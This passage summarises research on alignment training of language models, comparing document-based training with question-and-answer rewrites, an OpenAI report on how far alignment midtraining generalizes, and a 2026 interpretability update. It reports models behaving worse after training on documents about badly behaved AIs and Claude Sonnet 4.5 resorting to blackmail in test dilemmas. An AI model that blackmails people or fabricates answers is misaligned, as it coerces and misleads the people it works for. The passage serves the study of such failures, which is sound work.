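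Training on documents taught the model the constitution better than training on the same content rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training a model to answer questions about unfamiliar facts may teach it to make things up, which is Schulman's argument about hallucination.

The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage rewarded harmless behavior, so this was a fairly easy test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by contrast, reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behavior did make the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The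 two companies used different models and documents, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those used to test it, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.
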